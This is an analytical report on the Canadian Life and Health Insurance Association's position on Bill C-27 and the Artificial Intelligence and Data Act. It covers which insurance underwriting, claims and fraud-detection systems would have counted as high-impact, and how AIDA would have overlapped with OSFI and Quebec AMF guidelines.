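# The Canadian Life and Health Insurance Association's brief on Bill C-27 and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

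## Bill C-27, the insurers' association and the record of its brief

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, was a Canadian federal bill that would have replaced most of the country's privacy law for private companies and created its first general statute on artificial intelligence. The government introduced it in June 2022, and it died in January 2025 when the session of Parliament ended with the bill still in a House of Commons committee.

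Life and health insurers had an obvious stake in Bill C-27 because they rely on individuals' medical and financial information to decide whom to cover, what to charge and which claims to pay. Their trade body, the Canadian Life and Health Insurance Association (CLHIA), publicly backed the bill and asked for changes to it. A brief to the committee would be the best guide to those changes, but searches in English and French found no text of one, so its date, length, signatory and recommendations are unknown. For the same reason, a description of the brief as seeking clarity about AI in underwriting and claims, and as objecting to regulatory overlap, remains unconfirmed.

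### Three statutes in one bill

Part 1 of the bill, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), would have replaced most of the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), a statute from 2000 that governs how companies collect, use and disclose personal information. Part 2 would have set up a tribunal to hear appeals from the federal Privacy Commissioner's decisions and to impose penalties.

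Part 3 was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). Most of its duties applied to "high-impact" systems, and the scope of that category became one of the main disputes over the bill. The Government of Canada's *BILL C-27 / DIGITAL CHARTER PRIVACY REFORM*, a briefing note for Question Period, summarizes the main parts of the scheme as it stood in 2024. Companies that supplied or operated high-impact or general-purpose AI systems would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and "biased output", and to test and monitor the systems. Biased output was AIDA's term for output that treats people worse, without justification, on a ground that human rights law prohibits. A new Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner would have enforced these duties, with monetary penalties available. The 2024 federal budget set aside $5.1 million for the commissioner's office in 2024-25, although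 no statute had yet created it.

Very little of the bill mentioned insurance. In June 2022 the trade news site Insurance Portal reviewed its hundred-odd pages and picked out one provision, which would have let an organisation collect personal information without a person's knowledge or consent if the information was in a witness statement and was needed to assess, process or settle an insurance claim. An example would be a co-worker's account of a fall at work, given to a disability insurer. PIPEDA has had the same exception since 2015. Any gains or losses for insurers would therefore have come from the bill's general rules, which applied equally to banks and retailers.

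The Speaker of the House ruled in 2022 that members would vote on the privacy parts of the bill (Parts 1 and 2) separately from the AI part (Part 3). *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), the bill's page on openparliament.ca, a site that republishes the parliamentary record, therefore lists two second-reading votes on 24 April 2023, both of which passed. The ruling did not split the bill itself, so all three parts went to the same committee.

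### What the insurers do

The CLHIA is a voluntary association of insurance companies. Its president, Frank (2023), told a Senate committee that its members account for 99 per cent of Canada's life and health insurance business. They sell individual and group life insurance, disability insurance, supplementary health insurance (workplace plans that cover things like drugs and dental care), annuities and pensions.

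In 2015 the association's general counsel told MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the industry protected almost 28 million Canadians and paid them $76 billion a year in benefits. CLHIA's *The Latest*, the association's news page, reported that benefits reached a record $128 billion in 2023, up from $114 billion the year before. Frank reported that insurers paid out more than $50 billion in Ontario in 2021, with 90 per cent going to living policyholders as annuity, disability, supplementary health and other benefits.

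Two kinds of decision matter most for a law about data and AI.

Underwriting is the insurer's assessment of an applicant's risk. If a 45-year-old smoker applies for a twenty-year life policy, the insurer reads the health questionnaire, may ask for blood tests, and then offers cover at the ordinary price or a higher one, or refuses it.

Claims adjudication comes later, when a policyholder asks for money. For example, a nurse with a back injury stops work and claims under the hospital's disability plan. The insurer compares the medical reports with the plan's definition of disability, decides whether to pay the claim, and calculates the monthly amount.

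The CLHIA already had an AI project of its own in the second of these areas when Parliament took up the bill. In February 2022, four months before first reading, it announced that it would work with the company Shift Technology to run "advanced AI" over anonymized claim records pooled from group health insurers. The project was meant to find patterns of fraud across millions of records that no single insurer would see in its own files. Its task was to spot suspicious claims, which is narrower than deciding claims. A year later the association said its members would build on the pooling programme with joint investigations of health service providers.

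### Two public statements

The bill had its first reading on 16 June 2022. Four days later CLHIA (2022) issued a short statement in Frank's name, welcoming "the first substantial change in over 20 years" to Canada's privacy laws. Frank wanted Parliament to make passage "a top priority" when it returned in the fall. CLHIA also promised to review the bill in detail and to work with the government on changes that would promote "modern and consistent privacy protections". It didn't specify those changes or explain "consistent", which may well refer to the provinces, some of which have their own privacy statutes.

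The statement also never mentions artificial intelligence. Its closest reference to Part 3 is Frank's phrase "innovations and adaptations to technology". This is hardly surprising, with only four days to read such a long bill. But it does mean that the association was welcoming a privacy law, so quoting the statement as support for AIDA would be a stretch.

The association made its second statement on 10 February 2023, in its submission ahead of the federal budget. The summary on CLHIA's *The Latest* lists eight requests, most about workplace benefits, pensions, investment and tax. In the fourth, the association asks the government to "expeditiously move forward with Bill C-27" after making "some technical refinements".

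That phrase is the closest thing to a verdict on the bill in the two statements, and it is mild. An industry that thought the bill unworkable would be unlikely to ask for it to move quickly. But the summary doesn't list the refinements, and it describes C-27 only as a modernization of private-sector privacy legislation, so the refinements could easily all have been about privacy. The request also dates from February 2023, when the AI part of the bill was still the thin text of June 2022. The minister proposed rewriting much of that part nine months later, so the request can't show what the association thought of the rewrite.

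### The committee's study

After second reading, the House sent the bill to its Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU). The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2023) sent the committee a submission two days later, on 26 April. In September, Michael Walsh, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reported that committee members expected to start work on the bill on the 26th of that month, five months after the referral.

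The government proposed changes to AIDA while the committee was studying the bill. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023), François-Philippe Champagne, gave the committee an overview of the planned AIDA amendments on 3 October. On 17 October members asked for the full wording of the privacy amendments but agreed to wait for the AI amendments until the hearings turned to AIDA. The minister sent the wording of the AI amendments, including a new approach to defining high-impact systems, on 28 November, seventeen months after the bill was introduced.

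Witnesses who appeared in between had to discuss a law without having seen its replacement text. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses across the economy, testified on 31 October. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, its witness welcomed the promise of amendments but said the Chamber could not comment on them in substance until they were public and it had consulted its members. The witness suggested using the Speaker's ruling to let the privacy law go ahead "without delay" while the AI act got more consultation. This differs from the CLHIA's February request, which was for the whole bill to move.

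One member of the committee counted 86 witnesses and 59 briefs during its study. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce nonetheless complained that Canadian businesses had not been heard on AIDA. Its *Recommandation pour la tenue de nouvelles consultations* (2024), a letter of 13 February to the committee's chair, Joël Lightbound, asked for new consultations with industry to refine the act and make it compatible with other countries' rules.

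The two claims can be reconciled. The count covers all three parts of the bill, so a witness who discussed consent rules in October counts the same as one who discussed the AI amendments in January. The Chamber's complaint is weak if it means that business was absent from the study, since the Chamber itself testified. It is much stronger if it refers to the amended AI text, which arrived after that testimony. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) followed up with a detailed brief on that text on 1 March. Its members include insurers, but it was also writing for many other industries, so its letters can't be taken as the CLHIA's view.

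McCarthy Tétrault's *Understanding Bill C-27 from the INDU Committee review* (2024), a law firm's post of 5 April, reported that the committee had finished hearing witnesses and had published the briefs it had received and a list of the witnesses. Members then moved to clause-by-clause study, in which a committee votes on amendments to a bill's wording. They were continuing it on 15 April, with industry department officials available to answer questions, according to The Wire Report's *INDU committee takes out "accepted practices" language from C-27* (2024).

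Bill C-27 had not passed when the Governor General prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025, on the advice of the prime minister, Justin Trudeau. Prorogation ended the session, and the bill lapsed, as government bills do if they have not passed by then. A successor privacy bill, C-36, reached the House in 2026, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association criticized it.

### Did the association file a brief?

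The committee's website has briefs from other financial bodies, including one on AIDA from the Canadian Bankers Association. A brief from the life and health insurers would belong there too.

Neither of the association's public lists of submissions has an entry for Bill C-27. CLHIA's *Submissions*, the English list, runs from November 2021 to July 2025, which covers the bill's whole life. CLHIA's *Mémoires*, the French list, runs from May 2021 to September 2024. The association's news page also has no announcement of a C-27 brief between the bill's introduction and July 2024. Both lists have entries for other federal bills, including C-22, on the Canada Disability Benefit, in November 2022 and C-64, on pharmacare, in May 2024. The French list also has submissions on privacy law to Ontario and British Columbia from the summer and early fall of 2021. The association therefore files briefs on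 federal bills and writes to governments about privacy, and it usually lists these submissions.

The absence of a Bill C-27 brief from the association's two lists is some evidence that there was none, but it isn't conclusive, because the lists are incomplete. Frank's brief to the Senate committee on Bill C-47, dated 16 May 2023, is on the Senate's website but on neither list. A June 2023 pre-budget submission to British Columbia is on the news page but also missing from both. If the association could leave out a brief to the Senate in May 2023, it could have left out one to the House a few months later.

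There is also no known record of the CLHIA testifying at the Bill C-27 hearings. The meeting of 31 October 2023 would have been a natural occasion, since it included a panel of business groups. openparliament.ca lists the Canadian Marketing Association, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce and the Canadian Bankers Association at that meeting, but no evidence that the CLHIA took part has been found.

If the association did not appear before the committee on C-27, it departed from its earlier practice. In March 2015, when the same committee was studying Bill S-4, an earlier set of amendments to PIPEDA, the CLHIA sent its general counsel and a second lawyer, Anny Duval, to testify. S-4 added the witness-statement exception for insurance claims, which C-27 would have carried over.

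## Which insurance systems would have counted as high-impact

In June 2022, insurers could not tell from AIDA which of their systems would face the act's main duties, because the criteria for a high-impact system were left to regulations that did not yet exist. According to *Bill C-27*, a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, many stakeholders and parliamentarians asked the government how it would define the category. The government responded in its November 2023 amendments with a schedule of seven classes of use, which the cabinet could later extend, change or cut by regulation.

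Insurers had reason to care which systems counted as high-impact, since they can use AI at most stages of a policy. Torys' *AI and insurance* (2025), another law firm's guide, lists pricing, underwriting, claims processing and fraud detection among the uses.

### Testing the classes against insurance

Under the amendments, a system would have been high-impact if at least one of its intended uses "may reasonably be concluded to fall within" one of the listed classes. The classes covered employment decisions, services to individuals, biometric information, online content moderation, health care and emergency services, courts and tribunals, and policing, but none mentioned insurance.

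The services class matters most for insurance. It covered the use of AI "in matters relating to" decisions about "whether to provide services to an individual", about the "type or cost" of the services, and about who gets priority. The amendments didn't define "services", but insurance very likely qualifies. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department behind the bill, wanted this class to extend the protections of the Canadian Human Rights Act to AI, and human rights law already treats insurance as a service. Ontario's Human Rights Code, for example, has a special exception for insurance in its rules on equal treatment in services, which would make little sense if insurance weren't a service. The department also gave redlining as its example of discrimination. Redlining is the refusal of services to people because of the neighbourhood they live in, and it has a long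 history in insurance and mortgage lending.

If insurance is a service, then underwriting an individual applicant is a decision about whether to provide it, and pricing the policy is a decision about its cost. Workplace plans are harder to classify. An insurer that quotes a premium for a hospital's disability plan is pricing a contract with the hospital, so using a model only to set the group's rate arguably involves no decision about services "to an individual".

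Claims adjudication is harder to classify. Most policyholders would think that getting paid is the service, and "in matters relating to" is wide enough to support that reading. An insurer could argue instead that it provided the service when it sold the policy, and that paying a claim just settles a debt under the contract. Fraud detection is less directly connected to the service, because the tool only looks for suspicious claims and a person decides what to do about them. It would probably still fall within the class if a flag could delay or block a payment.

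The health care class covered AI "in matters relating to health care or emergency services", except medical devices, which Health Canada already regulates. The department's examples were systems that triage patients in an emergency ward or give health advice online, neither of which resembles an insurer's usual work. But the wording could also cover a system that decides whether a drug plan will pay for a cancer treatment, because that decision affects care. A life insurance model that uses medical records is a weaker candidate because it doesn't affect anyone's treatment.

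A few insurance tools might have fallen under the biometric class instead. An AI system that analysed a claimant's voice for signs of lying, for example, would be assessing the person's "behaviour or state of mind". Voice recognition that confirmed a caller's identity with their consent was exempt.

An insurance system could count as high-impact only if it was AI. The amended definition covered systems that use a model to make inferences, which the department said would separate AI from other computing. A model trained on past policyholders to predict an applicant's risk of death would meet this definition, but software that only looks up premiums in a table probably would not.

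### Duties and penalties

*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) combines the 2022 text and the amendments in one document, which makes it easy to see how the duties grew.

| Matter | June 2022 text | November 2023 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a system is high-impact | The company assesses its own system and records its reasons | The Commissioner can demand the company's assessment, and must then agree or disagree with reasons |
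| Risks of harm and biased output | Measures to identify, assess and reduce them, with monitoring | Similar measures, with tests of whether they work |
| Reliability | No specific duty | The system must work as intended, even in unusual conditions |
| Human oversight | No specific duty | Oversight features in the system, and people who oversee it in use |
| Public information | A plain-language description online, including the measures against risk | Much the same, from the company running the system |
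| When something goes wrong | Notify the minister of actual or likely material harm | Investigate suspected serious harm or failing safeguards; if confirmed, stop the system and report to the Commissioner |
| Internal governance | General records | Detailed records, an operating manual and a written accountability framework |

The amendments also divided the duties by role. A software company that sold a scoring model would have had duties before the launch, and the insurer running the model would have had duties during its use. If the insurer had reasonable grounds to believe that the software company had not met a requirement, the insurer would have had to make sure that it was met.

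A company that broke these rules would have committed an offence. The maximum fine would have been the greater of $10 million and 3 per cent of gross global revenue, or the greater of $5 million and 2 per cent under the summary procedure for less serious cases. Three per cent exceeds $10 million when revenue is above about $333 million, so the percentage would have set the limit for any large life insurer. An insurer with revenue of $10 billion would have faced a maximum fine of $300 million. A company could have defended itself by proving that it had exercised due diligence. The government could also have created administrative penalties by regulation, but it couldn't have both prosecuted a company and imposed an administrative penalty for the same breach.

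AIDA set heavier penalties, up to the greater of $25 million and 5 per cent of revenue, for offences such as knowingly building AI with illegally obtained personal information. These offences applied to any AI system, whether or not it was high-impact.

Insurance Business' *Privacy lawyer says Canada's proposed AI law is "fundamentally flawed"* quotes testimony by Barry Sookman, senior counsel at McCarthy Tétrault, who knew how big the fines could be but had "no idea what the regulations will require". The amendments only partly address that complaint. They list duties much more fully, but companies would have had to carry out most of them "in accordance with the regulations", which the government still had to write.

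### Two worked examples

An insurer might use a machine-learning model to score life insurance applications, including the one from the 45-year-old smoker. It would automatically offer the ordinary price to applicants with good scores and send the others to a human underwriter.

Under the 2022 text, the insurer would have had to assess whether the model was high-impact, but it couldn't have done so meaningfully without the criteria. It could only have guessed that the regulations would cover a system with this much influence over people's finances.

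Under the amendments, the model would almost certainly have been high-impact, because the insurer uses its score to decide whether to offer cover and at what price. The underwriter's role in difficult cases would not have changed this, because the definition of AI included systems that only make predictions or recommendations. Before launch, the developer would have had to look for likely problems, such as harsh scores for people with well-controlled diabetes, and test its remedies. The insurer would then have had to keep people overseeing the model, collect feedback from users and describe the model on a public website. If the insurer later retrained the model in a way that could weaken its safeguards, the retrained model would have counted as a new system.

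The duty to stop a system after "serious harm" would have been difficult to apply. The insurer might wrongly refuse the smoker because of a bad score, and the smoker might then die uninsured, leaving a family with a mortgage. The department's examples of serious harm were death and bodily harm, which suggests that financial loss wouldn't count. But AIDA's definition of "harm" included economic loss, and the amendments never defined "serious", so the insurer couldn't safely assume that the family's loss didn't count.

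A dental claims tool is a better test of the boundary. A patient claims for two crowns, and the tool flags the claim because it doesn't fit the dentist's usual billing. A human examiner then decides whether to pay. The tool can't refuse or reduce a claim, but the insurer pays unflagged claims the same day and flagged ones take a week.

The 2022 text leaves this case unresolved, as it does the life insurance model. The regulations could have exempted tools that only refer cases to a person, or treated them like any other tool.

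Under the amendments, the tool is probably high-impact. The insurer could reasonably argue that the tool checks the dentist's billing and that only the examiner makes decisions about the patient. But the patient is the one waiting for the money, the services class has no exemption for human review, and the claim relates at least loosely to health care.

The department said that duties would scale with risk and that a low-risk use within a high-impact class would need only minimal effort to reduce its risks. For the dental tool, that might have meant a short risk assessment and occasional checks on whether it flags some groups of patients more than others. The insurer would still have needed an accountability framework and a public description of the tool.

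### Pricing by age, sex and health

The duties on biased output are awkward for insurers, who set prices by treating people differently. A 60-year-old pays more than a 30-year-old for the same life cover, and a man usually pays more than a woman. People with serious illnesses pay still more or can't buy cover at all. AIDA took its list of prohibited grounds from the Canadian Human Rights Act, and the list includes age, sex and disability.

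AIDA defined biased output as output that "adversely differentiates, directly or indirectly and without justification" on one of those grounds. A higher premium for an older applicant adversely differentiates by age, so whether it counts as biased depends on whether it is justified. The act didn't explain what counts as justified, but it let the cabinet make regulations on the question, and the November 2023 amendments left that power in place.

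Human rights law deals in more detail with when insurers may treat people differently. Ontario's Human Rights Code lets them distinguish by age, sex, marital status, family status or disability if they have "reasonable and bona fide grounds". The Supreme Court of Canada interpreted that exception in 1992 in *Zurich Insurance Co. v. Ontario (Human Rights Commission)*, after a young, unmarried man complained that he paid more for car insurance than other drivers. The majority held that a discriminatory practice is reasonable if it rests on a sound and accepted insurance practice and there is no practical alternative. Zurich won because the industry didn't yet have the data to set prices another way, but the court also told insurers to work towards prices that don't depend on such grounds.

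A court would probably have read AIDA's "justification" in a similar way, which would have protected ordinary actuarial pricing. But AIDA referred only to the federal act's list of grounds, not to its exceptions, and never mentioned the provincial exceptions that insurers mostly rely on. An insurer would therefore have had good reason to want this protection stated explicitly.

AI also makes both parts of the *Zurich* test harder to meet. A new model with hundreds of variables may predict deaths well without being an "accepted" practice. And if the model can predict risk from detailed health data, the insurer will find it harder to claim that it has no practical alternative to using sex.

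Indirect discrimination is a separate problem. A pricing model might use postal codes that closely track ethnic origin, even though it has no data on ethnicity itself. Ontario's insurance exception doesn't cover race or ethnic origin, so an insurer couldn't use it to defend such pricing.

AIDA would have required insurers to identify, assess and reduce the risk of bias, but it would not have made each biased output an offence. An insurer that tested its life insurance model properly could have been within the law even if the model still produced an unfair refusal.

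### The dispute over scope

The CLHIA's view of the classes is unknown, but other business groups gave the committee theirs.

The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought the classes were far too broad because the schedule did not tie any listed use to a likely harm or a minimum level of importance. It called the services class "incredibly broad" and pointed out that it might cover home maintenance or entertainment. It proposed limiting the class to government services, which would have excluded private insurers from it.

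However, the Chamber also wanted a new general definition of high-impact, based on uses with a material or legal effect in important areas of life, including insurance. The life insurance model would still have been high-impact, since refusing someone cover is a material effect. The dental tool probably wouldn't have been. The Chamber also suggested limiting the employment class to decisions made without human review. If Parliament had applied the same limit to insurance, it would have excluded the dental tool and perhaps the part of the life insurance model that refers cases to an underwriter.

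The Chamber also complained that AIDA would reach further than the European Union's AI Act. That may be true in general, but it is a poor argument for exempting life insurers, because the EU act, as adopted in 2024, lists AI used to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. The comparison is a better argument for exempting the dental tool, since the EU's insurance entry doesn't mention claims.

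The Canadian Bankers Association's *Submission to Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024) was more moderate. It accepted classes but asked for risk thresholds within them, so that a low-risk system wouldn't carry the same obligations as a dangerous one. The amendments allowed regulations to treat different "categories" of system differently but didn't define the word, and the bankers wanted the distinction in the act itself. This seems reasonable, as the department's promise of minimal effort for low-risk uses was in an explanatory note, which the Chamber correctly said had no legal effect. The amendments did require companies to consider risk and the size of their business when writing an accountability framework, but that was only one of the duties.

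Both groups also objected to publishing companies' measures against risk, especially for systems that detect financial crime. An insurer could make the same objection about the dental tool. If its website explained how the tool avoids flagging honest dentists, a dentist committing fraud could use that information to avoid detection. The bankers suggested publishing a general description and giving the details to the minister or Commissioner on request. That would keep the regulator informed, but patients would learn less about why their claims were delayed.

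Konikoff, Alford-Duguid and Mendelsohn Aviv (2023) wrote *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology regarding Bill C-27* for the Canadian Civil Liberties Association two months before the classes appeared. They wanted the act to define high-impact systems by their potential for harm, including harm to privacy, dignity and autonomy, and to add lighter duties for systems with less impact. Under that scheme, the dental tool would still be regulated if it fell below the top tier, and the insurer might have to explain how the tool reached its result and how accurate it was.

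The business groups answered that wide coverage would waste money on harmless systems and discourage companies, particularly small ones, from using AI. That is a fair objection to imposing the full set of duties on every tool, but it has less force against lighter duties for lower-impact tools, which are fairly close to what the bankers wanted. The law professor Gillian Hadfield, in *Submission on Bill C 27*, also preferred to define the category by degree of impact. But Hadfield thought a list of sectors would make AIDA too narrow, while the Chamber thought it made the act too broad.

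The gap was much wider on bias. Konikoff and colleagues wanted to delete "without justification" from the definition of biased output, along with the cabinet's power to define the phrase. They worried that regulators could use that power to excuse discrimination. But the deletion would have made a life insurer's higher premium for a 60-year-old count as biased output, however good the mortality data behind it. The bankers, by contrast, described the act's aim as preventing "unjustified" bias. Parliament could have written a test like the one in *Zurich* into the act, which would have met much of the civil liberties concern without threatening age-based pricing.

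## Overlap with existing insurance regulation

Canadian insurers already answered to several regulators when Parliament took up AIDA, and the act would have added another. An insurer could fairly object to explaining the same model to three regulators, but each has a different job, so some requirements that seemed repetitive would have given customers new protection.

### Who supervises an insurer's model

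The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises the financial soundness of federally regulated insurers, which include most of the large life companies. It assesses whether an insurer will have enough money to pay its policyholders decades from now. An underwriting model matters to OSFI mainly because inaccurate scores could lead the insurer to charge too little for coverage.

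The provinces regulate insurance contracts and market conduct, meaning how insurers and their agents treat customers. Ontario's regulator is the Financial Services Regulatory Authority (FSRA), and British Columbia's is the BC Financial Services Authority. In Quebec, the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF) oversees both financial soundness and conduct.

OSFI and the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada reported in 2024 that about half of federally regulated financial institutions, which include banks as well as insurers, used AI in 2023, up from about 30 per cent in 2019. They also reported that about 70 per cent expected to use it by 2026.

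### Why AIDA relied on the trade power

Canada's constitution gives the provinces power over "property and civil rights", which includes most contracts. Parliament has power over trade and commerce and over criminal law. *Citizens Insurance Co. v. Parsons* (1881) helped set the boundary between provincial and federal powers. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, then Canada's highest court of appeal, upheld an Ontario law on fire insurance policies. It held that the federal trade power covers trade across borders but not the contracts of a single trade within a province.

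Parliament therefore couldn't simply have told insurers how to use AI when selling policies. According to Guilmain, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, the 2022 version of AIDA was meant to set common requirements for international and interprovincial trade in AI systems and to prohibit conduct that could cause serious harm. Under the November 2023 amendments from the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, the act would still have applied only to systems that companies supplied or used in the course of international or interprovincial trade.

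A national life insurer that ran one model in Toronto for applicants across the country would almost certainly have met that condition, but a small insurer that built its own model and sold policies in a single province might not have. According to openparliament.ca, one witness told the committee that Parliament lacked competence over "the vast majority of situations" of this local kind. That is less of a problem in life insurance, where large national companies do most of the business. But researchers at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute also argued, in Canadian Lawyer's *Anchoring AI legislation in criminal law puts it in a ‘precarious position’*, that relying on the trade and criminal law powers could limit Parliament's ability to regulate AI effectively.

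Overlap between federal and provincial rules isn't unconstitutional in itself. An article in Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, points out that the Supreme Court now lets both levels of government legislate for valid purposes in the same area, and argues that AI suits this kind of shared regulation. Any complaint from insurers would therefore be about cost and confusion.

### Two guidelines that start on the same day

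The federal rules on models are in OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions. A 2017 version covered banks and other deposit-taking institutions but not insurers. In November 2023, the same month as the AIDA amendments, OSFI published a draft that extended the guideline to insurers, and it issued the final text in September 2025.

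Quebec's AI-specific rules came later. The AMF consulted on a draft guideline from July to November 2025, and its chief executive signed the final version on 30 March 2026, according to the AMF's *Bulletin de l'Autorité des marchés financiers* (2026). The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027, a date the Chambre de l'assurance's *AI in Insurance* (2026) repeated in August. The law firm BLG's *Québec's AMF lays out its expectations for the use of AI* (2026) calls it the first guideline on AI from a provincial financial regulator.

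Neither guideline is in effect yet. When the committee was hearing witnesses, life insurers could only have complained that AIDA would duplicate future AI rules under these guidelines. OSFI's draft made that duplication reasonable to expect.

The guidelines also cover different systems. E-23 applies to models in general, including statistical techniques and methods based on expert judgment, so it can cover a conventional mortality model that might not have counted as AI under AIDA. Companies asked OSFI to narrow this definition. In the letter published with *Guideline E-23*, Amar Munipalle replied that OSFI had intentionally left it broad. Quebec's guideline, the AMF's *Guideline for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers only AI systems but applies to every use of them, whether or not the use involves client records.

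### One underwriting model under three sets of rules

Suppose a large federal insurer, also authorized in Quebec, uses the model that scored the 45-year-old smoker's life insurance application. The table compares the insurer's main duties, including those AIDA would have given to the model's developer.

| Duty | AIDA as amended | E-23 | Quebec's AI guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess possible harm and bias before launch, and test the remedies | Rate the model's risk, including its financial impact, complexity and effects on customers; review it independently | Rate the system's risk; list variables that would be discriminatory to use |
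| Monitoring | Have people oversee the model, test the safeguards and collect users' feedback | Set performance thresholds and watch for deterioration | Monitor according to risk; document the groups for which the insurer monitors and corrects bias |
| Records | Keep proof of compliance, data records, an operating manual and an accountability framework | Keep an inventory showing the model's owner, data, approved uses and limits | Keep an inventory, the reasons for choosing the system and a record of corrections |
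| Disclosure | Publish a description of the model and its safeguards | No duty to inform customers | Explain AI-based decisions to clients; tell them when they are communicating with AI and offer a person |
| Reporting of harm | If serious harm is confirmed, stop the system and report to the Commissioner | Pass performance problems up within the company | Report on discriminatory variables to "relevant" bodies, which the guideline doesn't name |

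The first three rows contain most of the real duplication. All three sets of rules would have required the insurer to assess the model before using it, monitor it afterwards and keep records of both. One team could do much of this work once for all three. The Quebec guideline suggests using the existing model inventory for AI systems, so an insurer shouldn't need to build a second one. Under AIDA, the same team would probably have had to put its tests into whatever form the regulations required for the Commissioner.

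But similar tests can serve different purposes. OSFI defines model risk as the risk of "adverse financial impact" from a model, with examples such as losses, inadequate capital and damage to reputation. If the underwriting model is too generous to people with heart disease, the insurer will collect too little in premiums and could eventually struggle to pay claims, which is clearly a soundness problem. If the model wrongly refuses 300 people with well-controlled diabetes, those applicants could be left without life insurance, but losing their business would have little effect on a large insurer's finances.

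OSFI does consider those applicants. E-23 includes customer impacts among the factors in a risk rating and tells companies to consider biased outcomes when they decide to use AI. OSFI's *Backgrounder* says model risks can affect consumer protection. Still, the guideline links unfair outputs to "reputational risks", and a company could give a model a low rating if its mistakes hurt few people and cost little. The dental claims tool could easily get such a rating, so AIDA would probably have added protection there that E-23 may not provide.

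The AMF guideline fills much more of this gap. Under the guideline, an insurer should list prohibited variables and proxies for them, such as postal codes, and promptly change any system it finds using a discriminatory variable. The guideline also acknowledges that Quebec's human rights charter allows some distinctions in insurance, which AIDA never did explicitly.

The AMF softened the text after consultation. BLG notes that the final version no longer includes bias and discrimination analyses in its list of assessments for validating a system. This weakens the text somewhat, but discrimination and bias remain among the risks that should prompt an insurer to validate a system again. Insurers' discretion over their own risk ratings is a bigger weakness, because those ratings determine how closely they check each system.

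AIDA and the Quebec guideline would have complemented each other on disclosure. The web page required under AIDA would have let a journalist or researcher see how the insurer used its model, but the smoker couldn't have learned from it why the insurer refused the application. The AMF expects the insurer to explain that decision clearly and simply, even if the AI only made a recommendation to an employee.

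Only AIDA had a clear duty to report serious harm to an outside authority, though insurers already report some technology failures. In a submission to FSRA, CLHIA (2023) noted that federal institutions had been required to report material technology and cyber incidents to OSFI since August 2021, and that Quebec had its own reporting rule. Those rules suit events such as a hacked database or a system crash, but it is less clear that they cover a model that wrongly refuses people without any technical fault.

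### What the association has asked for

The same submission is the CLHIA's clearest known statement on regulatory duplication. FSRA had proposed guidance on IT risk, including incident reporting. The CLHIA replied that separate reporting requirements in each jurisdiction created "a duplication of effort and undue burden" and could delay a company's response in the critical first days. It wanted insurers to report to their primary regulator and regulators to share the information with each other.

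The CLHIA made a related argument about market conduct in November 2022. British Columbia had its own code for insurers alongside national guidance on the fair treatment of customers. The CLHIA proposed that the province either adopt the national guidance or drop a supplemental guideline and let insurers choose whether to follow the code or the guidance. Two months later, it asked Prince Edward Island to harmonize its insurance act with those of other provinces.

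None of these requests was about AI. The association's 2024 federal budget submission, dated 9 February, doesn't appear to address AI either, judging by its subject labels, which are disability, workplace benefits and drug costs. The following year, after AIDA had died, the association's pre-budget submission asked for more harmonization of regulation and cyber reporting across provinces, according to Investment Executive (2025).

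The requests consistently favour one set of rules and one place to send a report. The CLHIA would therefore probably have disliked sending separate AI reports to a new commissioner. It is much less clear that it would have wanted insurers exempted from AIDA, since in the Ontario case it accepted the need to report but objected to having to report several times.

### Exemption, deemed compliance or coordination

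Parliament could have exempted insurers' models from the high-impact classes, as the amendments did for medical devices. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry justified the medical device exemption by citing Health Canada's "rigorous pre-market assessment system". Insurance doesn't fit that precedent well, because under both guidelines the insurer arranges the review of its own model, and neither requires a regulator to approve an underwriting model before launch.

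Under the amendments, insurers could also have asked the cabinet to remove underwriting from the list on the ground that other laws adequately regulated it. Before adding, changing or deleting a class, the cabinet would have had to consider whether another federal or provincial act "adequately regulated" the uses in question. But this was only one of four factors, which included the severity of possible harm, and they applied only to later changes to the list. The minister wrote that the original list was also designed to avoid duplicating other laws, but it had no exclusion for insurance.

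Deemed compliance, a narrower solution, would have treated an insurer that met one regulator's requirements as having met another's equivalent requirements. For example, a risk assessment and independent review under E-23 could have satisfied part of AIDA's assessment duty if the review also tested for harm to applicants. The insurer would still have had to publish a description and report serious harm. The CLHIA's proposal in British Columbia to let insurers follow either of two conduct texts was based on a similar principle.

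The amendments contained no rule deeming insurers compliant with AIDA if they followed existing insurance regulation. They did allow regulations to treat categories of AI systems differently, so the government might have been able to accept documents prepared under Guideline E-23 as evidence under AIDA. That would have removed much of the duplicate paperwork, and applicants refused coverage would not have had to rely for protection on rules about insurers' financial soundness.

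The amendments mainly offered coordination. The AI and Data Commissioner could have shared relevant information with OSFI and provincial financial regulators, and OSFI could have shared information in return. The Commissioner could also have made arrangements to assist OSFI with AI. But provincial regulators were not on the lists of bodies that could send information back or enter into such arrangements. This is a serious omission for insurance, because the provinces supervise how insurers treat customers.

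Information sharing also helps regulators more than it helps companies. It could have led to a single reporting form, close to what the CLHIA wanted in Ontario, but the amendments didn't require one. An insurer might have filed the same facts with OSFI and the Commissioner, then had to answer questions from both.

### The case for a common standard

Leaving AI to sector regulators disadvantages some consumers. If an insurer uses the same model to refuse one applicant in Gatineau, Quebec, and another across the river in Ottawa, the AMF will expect it, from May 2027, to explain the decision to the Gatineau applicant. E-23 sets no equivalent expectation for the Ottawa applicant. The insurer may explain both decisions to avoid running two procedures, but otherwise the Ottawa applicant would have to rely on other law.

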